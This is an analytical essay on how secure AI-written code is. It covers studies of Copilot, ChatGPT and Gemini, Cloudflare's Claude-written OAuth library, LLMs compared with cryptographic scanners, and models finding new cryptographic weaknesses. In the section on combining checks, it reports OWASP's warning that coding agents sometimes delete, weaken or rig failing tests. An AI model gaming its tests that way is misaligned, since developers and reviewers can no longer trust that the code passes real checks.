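One developer had a working Gmail program and asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot recommended encrypted storage for credentials, among other things, but the developer stopped there and left the code unchanged. The other developer told Copilot to act as a security expert when writing the connection code. The first answer still had all three misuses and accepted every certificate, though it included a note to replace that part before production. When the developer asked Copilot to double-check the security, it switched to Java's normal certificate check.

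Mousavi and colleagues then tested what the other developers might have gained. They added one message to the end of each of the 38 chats that were still available: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices".

In the connection task, Copilot fixed the protocol version in 13 of 14 programs and corrected the only one that accepted every certificate. It added the name check to 42% of the programs that lacked it and recommended it for 45% of the rest. Those percentages fit 8 of 19 programs and 5 of the other 11, which would mean that Copilot neither added nor recommended the check for six developers.

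The message worked less well for the Gmail task. Copilot warned about stored secrets and access tokens, but its fixes for the tokens, such as hidden files, were inadequate. It didn't mention the `state` value or PKCE.

This result is better than what general requests achieved with GPT-3.5 in 2024, and developers can send the message without knowing about the flaws. But the researchers sent it themselves, so the test doesn't show how many developers would have applied the advice. They also don't report whether the revised programs still worked, and they didn't test whether the message could damage sound programs.

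### Developers who knew the risks

None of the developers that Bappy and colleagues observed began by asking for security, although they knew the risks. Fourteen of the study's 15 developers did a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could write a feature that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up different users' files.

Two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One, with about a year and a half of professional experience, read the code for updating profiles and saw that it took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit someone else's profile by sending that person's ID. The other finished a fix and asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It warned that someone could overload the server, which the developer admitted not having considered.

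The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. One said he wouldn't accept the same result in his job, so the low stakes may have made the participants look more careless than they are at work. But they had been interviewed about security first, which should have made them more alert to it.

Bappy and colleagues found no link between security performance and whether developers had started their careers before or after AI assistants became common. But with only two successes among 14 people working on different tasks, the study was very unlikely to detect one. They also conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The interviews support this, and one developer said AI tools had made him lazy about reading code line by line. However, the study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show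 how much of the neglect is new.

### Errors that participants missed

Programmers also miss errors when their only task is to find them. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions on general programming and found incorrect information in 52% of them. The most common problem was that ChatGPT misunderstood the question. The study used the free GPT-3.5, so the 52% is weak evidence about current chatbots.

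In one study, 12 people, all but one of them students, judged ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones for 20 minutes. They could run the code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow. They overlooked the misinformation in incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in about 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

Seven participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, the researchers found no significant link between missing an error and being familiar with the topic. With 12 people and 56 pairs of answers, they could have detected only a strong link.

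In some ways, chatbot users have a harder task than the participants, who knew they were supposed to judge correctness. Four participants found mistakes by comparing the two answers, but a chatbot user usually has only one. All the participants tested some of the code, which helps find ordinary bugs but is much less useful for security flaws. People may therefore overlook security flaws at a higher rate than the 39% in the study, although better models now make fewer errors.

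### Knowledge, suspicion and time

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, lists prompt design, task specification and developer expertise among the main influences on code quality. Their effects are hard to separate because experts probably also write better prompts. Some users might gain more from a follow-up because they know about security, because they are suspicious enough to ask, or because they spend more time on the answer.

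None of these studies assigned security knowledge at random, so the evidence on its effect is all correlational. In Perry and colleagues' analysis, not having taken a security course was associated with roughly half the odds of a secure solution, about the same reduction as having the assistant. Participants with security experience also copied fewer of the assistant's answers on the encryption task (9%, compared with 22% for the others) and the database task (7%, compared with 25%), with little difference on the signing and folder tasks. These figures suggest that knowledge helps people reject bad answers, but they don't measure whether it helps them get better ones through follow-up.

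There is better evidence that suspicion helps, because Mousavi and colleagues added the same message to every chat, whatever the developer knew. It led Copilot to fix flaws the developers hadn't asked about. Bappy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave developers insecure answers that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code, so a tool or employer can encourage some caution without first teaching people cryptography.

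General distrust of AI doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check its code. Most of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, but few checked the code for security. Garousi and colleagues quote an industry report in which 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code, yet fewer than half consistently verified it. Sajadi and colleagues found that real users took up only about one in five of the security remarks ChatGPT made without being asked.

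Security knowledge probably matters more for the flaws a general request misses. Copilot didn't mention the missing `state` value when asked to improve security, so a developer would have had to know about the flaw to ask about it. Knowledge may also help people decide which suggestions to apply, but the developer who asked for a review of the Gmail program and then left was confident about security and still didn't use the advice.

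None of the studies varied how much time people had. The Copilot study allowed two hours for both tasks. Judging by the average times, participants finished in about 49 minutes if they had Copilot for the Gmail program and about 76 if they had it for the connection, so most had time for another message. Their pay didn't depend on how secure their code was, so they had little reason to stay and check it. Developers responsible for a real product might use the time differently.

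## Expert review and what could replace it

Developers who judge their own AI-assisted code often miss its flaws and still feel confident in it. The traditional safeguard for code that protects payments or medical records is expert review, in which someone trained in security examines the code or design and is accountable for the conclusion. Scanners, tests and a second AI model cost less, and by late 2026 the best models could do original research in cryptography. How much of the expert's work these tools can take over depends on what the expert does.

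### What an expert adds

A specific follow-up fixes flaws that a general one leaves alone, but somebody has to know what to ask about. An OAuth specialist, for example, would routinely look for the `state` value, which Copilot never mentioned when it reviewed the Gmail programs.

An expert's approval also applies only to the code reviewed. A programmer who has had good answers from a chatbot has learned something about it, but its next answer may be different even if the question is the same.

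Whether code is secure often depends on facts outside the code, such as whether a program that uses CBC sends its messages over a network. Programmers seldom include these facts in a prompt, often because they don't know they matter, but an expert can ask for them. A coding agent that can read the whole project will find some of them, but not others, such as who has access to the backups.

A second model may miss the same flaws as the first. Sajadi and colleagues tested three chatbots from different companies, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much the errors overlap. If the chatbots had missed flaws independently, the chance of all three missing a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, which is 34% in the first set of questions (0.60 × 0.72 × 0.78) and 64% in the second. All three would then have missed about 147 of the 300 flaws, but they missed 195. Part of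 the excess must come from flaws that are hard for anyone to see. However, 79 of the 195 came from the set chosen because somebody on Stack Overflow had pointed out the flaw.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, provides a well-documented example of experts reviewing AI-written security code. In early 2025 it published a library for building OAuth servers, which issue the tokens that let one application act for a user in another. Cloudflare says that Claude wrote most of the library, and that security experts reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. The lead engineer had expected to laugh at Claude's code and was surprised by how good it was.

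The commit history, a public log of changes to the code, includes many of the engineers' prompts. In one, an engineer asked Claude to encrypt stored data so that only someone with a valid token could read it. Claude's design encrypted the data with a key, then encrypted that key with a SHA-256 hash of the token. But the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it beside the encrypted key, so anyone who copied the database could have decrypted all the data.

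The engineer noticed this and explained it to Claude. Claude then suggested PBKDF2 with 100,000 rounds, and the engineer rejected that too, because slowing down guesses helps with weak passwords but wastes time on long random tokens. They settled on HMAC, a hash function that takes a key, with a fixed key written into the source code. This key doesn't need to be secret, because it only has to make the new hash differ from the stored one, though a scanner with a rule against hard-coded keys might well flag it. An inexperienced programmer could easily have accepted the first design, and might have changed the last one unnecessarily.

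The reviewers missed other flaws. An OAuth server should send users back only to addresses that the application has registered. The library checked the address late in the process but not at the start, where the check matters much more. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes this as a basic and well-known mistake. The library's author writes there that he knew about the requirement and thought about it a lot, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code. Whether an attacker could exploit the flaw depended on the application built on the library.

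OSV's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025) records another flaw, which let an attacker skip the PKCE check. Cloudflare fixed both in the same release.

A reviewer reading line by line can easily overlook a check that isn't there. Writing a test for each of the standard's requirements would have been a better way to find the first flaw, since a single test with an unregistered address would have exposed it. Review caught at least one serious flaw and missed at least two, but the case can't show how much it helped overall because nobody built a comparable library without it.

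Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* attributes some of the difficulty to the speed of AI coding, because reviewers have to understand in detail code that may change substantially after the next prompt. Ory sells identity software and has a commercial interest in discouraging companies from writing their own, but the point about reviewers' workload is plausible.

### The case against relying on experts

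Programmers had a poor record with cryptography long before chatbots. Elsayed and colleagues cite a study by Egele and colleagues in which 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps (88%) misused at least one cryptographic function. Recognised expertise doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since people with security badges have posted flawed answers on Stack Overflow. In March 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described manually produced software as "consistently vulnerable" and called the chance to disrupt that status quo a huge opportunity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

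The strongest argument for automatic checks is that experts are in such short supply that most code never gets an expert review, so the realistic alternative is often no check. Suppose experts find 90% of flaws but have time for only one program in twenty, while a model finds half and can check every program. If flaws are spread evenly, the experts find 4.5% of them and the model finds 50%. In practice, organisations send experts to the code where a flaw would do the most damage, so this calculation supports checking everything automatically but gives little reason to take experts off the critical parts.

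Experts can also approve something that later turns out to be unsound. A careful reviewer in 2025 would have accepted well-established algorithms in which AI models have since found mathematical weaknesses.

### ChatGPT against the scanners

Several studies in 2024 compared language models with static analysis at finding cryptographic mistakes. Firouzi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to assess the security of each of the 171 Java test programs in CryptoAPI-Bench, 136 with a misuse and 35 without, and to identify any vulnerabilities. They compared the results with published ones for CryptoGuard, the best scanner in earlier tests.

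They scored both with the F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of warnings that are right) and recall R (the share of flaws found):

F = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-3.5 averaged 86% over twelve kinds of misuse, and CryptoGuard averaged 87%. GPT-3.5 was better at finding predictable keys (92% against 77%) and worse at spotting too few rounds of key derivation (59% against 77%). In one answer, it correctly identified a count of 1,020 but then reported it as less than 1,000.

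Both averages look better than they are, because 136 of the 171 test programs are flawed. A tool that raised an alarm on every program would have a precision of about 80% and a recall of 100%, for an F-measure of 89% over the whole benchmark. The averages over categories aren't exactly comparable with that figure, but they are clearly weak evidence of whether a checker can recognise sound code.

Twenty of the sound programs set up a weak option and then replace it with a safe one before use. Firouzi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on each one three times, and it raised a false alarm in 54 of the 60 runs. If a programmer asked it to fix whatever it found, those alarms could lead to needless rewrites.

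The researchers then wrote a detailed prompt for each kind of misuse, with rules, worked examples and instructions to follow the program's logic. The average rose to 94.6%, and false alarms on the twenty programs fell from 54 to 19 out of 60. The researchers had developed the prompts after seeing where GPT-3.5 failed on the same benchmark, which favours the chatbot. The F-measure was also above 90% on 34 new programs, so the gain didn't come only from fitting the prompts to the benchmark. The prompts contained much of what an expert would know, including which kind of mistake to look for.

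*Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (Andersson and Monperrus, 2026) summarises this study and two others from 2024 as showing that language models detect more kinds of misuse than scanners but raise more false alarms. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of late-2026 models with the same scanners.

Scanners also disagree with one another. Andersson and Monperrus ran four of them on 328 open-source Go projects. The scanners flagged 6,152 places in the code, and all four agreed on only 1.3% of them. Some disagreement was inevitable, because one scanner covers 13 of the study's 14 kinds of misuse and another only four, and two crashed on some projects. But even on connection settings, which all four cover, they agreed on just 80 of 1,391 places. For weak random numbers, one scanner raised 2,517 alerts and the others 17, 14 and none.

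The researchers checked five connection alerts that all four scanners had raised, and all five were real. Of five that only Gosec had raised, three were false. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that reviewers could reasonably start with the alerts that several tools raise.

Scanners do even worse on unusual code. *From base cases to backdoors*, a 2025 study of how real programs call cryptographic functions, tested popular scanners on 23 basic but slightly unconventional ways of writing a misuse and found 12 that no scanner could work out. More than a fifth of the 59,002 unconventional calls the researchers had collected were written in one of those 12 ways. Most of those calls may be safe, but a scanner would have trouble telling whether they are.

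### What models know about cryptography

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models, the newest from mid-2025, with human experts on three kinds of task. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge of concepts. In the capture-the-flag challenges, taken from hacking competitions, the solver is given a flawed encryption program and its output and has to recover a hidden text. The proof problems come from university cryptography courses.

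| Task | Best model | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 multiple-choice questions | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% (best expert) |
| 150 capture-the-flag challenges | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% (average, on 100 of them) |
| 30 proof problems | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% (average) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best models match or surpass experts at memorising concepts, exploiting common vulnerabilities and writing routine proofs. The scores fully support this only for concepts. The models did well on challenges built around well-known flaws, but scored 25 points below experts on the full set of challenges. They also scored nearly nine points lower on proofs, even though each model's score was the best of three runs. A challenge counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which is a fair rule for an attacker but too generous for someone who needs one dependable answer.

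Some of the failures would matter in a review. The models tended to apply familiar attacks instead of analysing the given program. Some of their proofs looked correct at first but had critical gaps, which made grading harder for the experts. GPT-4.1 also gave the remainder of 44² divided by 187 as 65 instead of 66.

Models have since gone well beyond this level. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The HAWK result took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

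In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judges the HAWK attack very meaningful and the AES attack a small step. He notes that the model needed remarkably little direction. It combined known techniques more thoroughly than people had, which he thinks AI is especially good at.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies have withheld their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. The statement shows that the strongest models can now do cryptographic research that matters in practice.

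### Finding a flaw and avoiding one

A model that finds new weaknesses in cryptography may still write a program with a constant salt, because the two tasks require different skills.

In a directed search, the model has a specific target, can work for hours and needs to succeed only once. A routine answer takes seconds or minutes, the user has usually asked for something other than security, and every security choice in the code has to be right. A model with a 5% chance of finding a weakness on each independent attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding it at least once in 50 attempts. A model that makes each security choice correctly 95% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten independent choices in a program right, so about two in five of its programs would be flawed.

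The tasks also require different knowledge. The December discoveries concern the mathematics of the algorithms, while most of the flaws in chatbots' answers come from misusing sound algorithms. Mathematical skill doesn't help a model judge whether the password in a program is a placeholder.

Sun and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the gap. Their coding agents named flaws in their own code far more often when asked about bugs than unprompted, even though the code and model were the same. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison between cryptographic research and routine cryptographic code, so that contrast is supported only by argument.

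If the argument is right, the recent advances support using models as reviewers more than trusting their first answers, since reviewing is a directed search. One obstacle is that somebody has to check the results, because Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Checking is easy when the model can supply working proof, as with the HAWK attack, which anyone can run against a weakened version of the scheme. It is harder when the model claims that a design is sound.

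The other obstacle is that programmers may only have access to weaker models than the ones behind the December findings. Those models are unreleased, and Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards needn't prevent a model from reviewing a customer's own code.

### Comparing the checks

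Each kind of check has its own blind spots.

| Check | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | Known bad calls and settings anywhere in the program, such as ECB | Missing protections, unsafe combinations, unusual code | Sorting out false alarms |
| Security tests | Bad behaviour that shows when the program runs, such as accepting an altered message | Keys in the source code, slow-hash settings, anything the tester didn't think of | Writing a test for each requirement |
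| Second model | Many kinds of flaw, including ones no scanner has a rule for | Flaws that similar models also miss, facts outside the prompt | False alarms and answers that vary |
| Human expert | Design errors, unsafe combinations, problems that depend on the setting | Omissions, details in long or fast-changing code | Time and money |

The program from post 3451670, which joined a username and a password without a separator, shows how the checks complement each other. A scanner could find the hard-coded password. A test could reveal that two users share a key, but only if the tester tried two username and password pairs that join into the same text. ChatGPT missed the shared key when it reviewed its own program, but the human reviewers found it.

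The benefit of adding a check depends on how far its misses overlap with those of the others. If two checks each miss 30% of flaws independently, only 9% get past both. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two models each miss 30% of flaws, both miss the same flaw 9% of the time when their misses are independent, but 19.5% of the time when the correlation between them is 0.5. A slightly less accurate second model that misses different flaws can therefore be more useful than a better one that resembles the first. The same reasoning favours combining different kinds of check, such as adding tests, which don't depend on anyone reading the code correctly.

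That advantage disappears if the AI that wrote the code also writes the tests. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that such tests provide no independent assurance, because agents sometimes delete failing tests, weaken them or write tests that confirm the faulty behaviour. It recommends writing the tests for cryptographic operations, logins and permissions by hand.

### Who answers for the result

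OWASP also advises that every AI-written change should have a human owner who has reviewed and understood it and is responsible for its security. An AI reviewer's approval shouldn't count as a substitute. This advice is professional judgement, not an experimental finding. Part of it would hold even if models reviewed code better than people did, because a company can discipline or retrain an employee who approves a bad change, and a customer can sue the company, but nobody can do either to a chatbot.

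Being responsible for code doesn't ensure that someone finds its flaws. Cloudflare's engineer, who publicly took the blame for the missing check, had still overlooked it. Responsibility does give people a reason to look, which the developers in the Copilot study lacked. OWASP's rule also depends on owners understanding what they approve, and few of the developers in Bappy and colleagues' study even reviewed their code for security.

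Government advice is also cautious, though less settled. In March 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture wrote about vibe coding, in which people have AI write software and use it with little or no review. Computer Weekly reports that he called it an "intolerable risk" for many organisations currently, but also saw in it "glimpses of a new paradigm". Horne makes that future conditional on developers training AI coding tools from the outset not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities.
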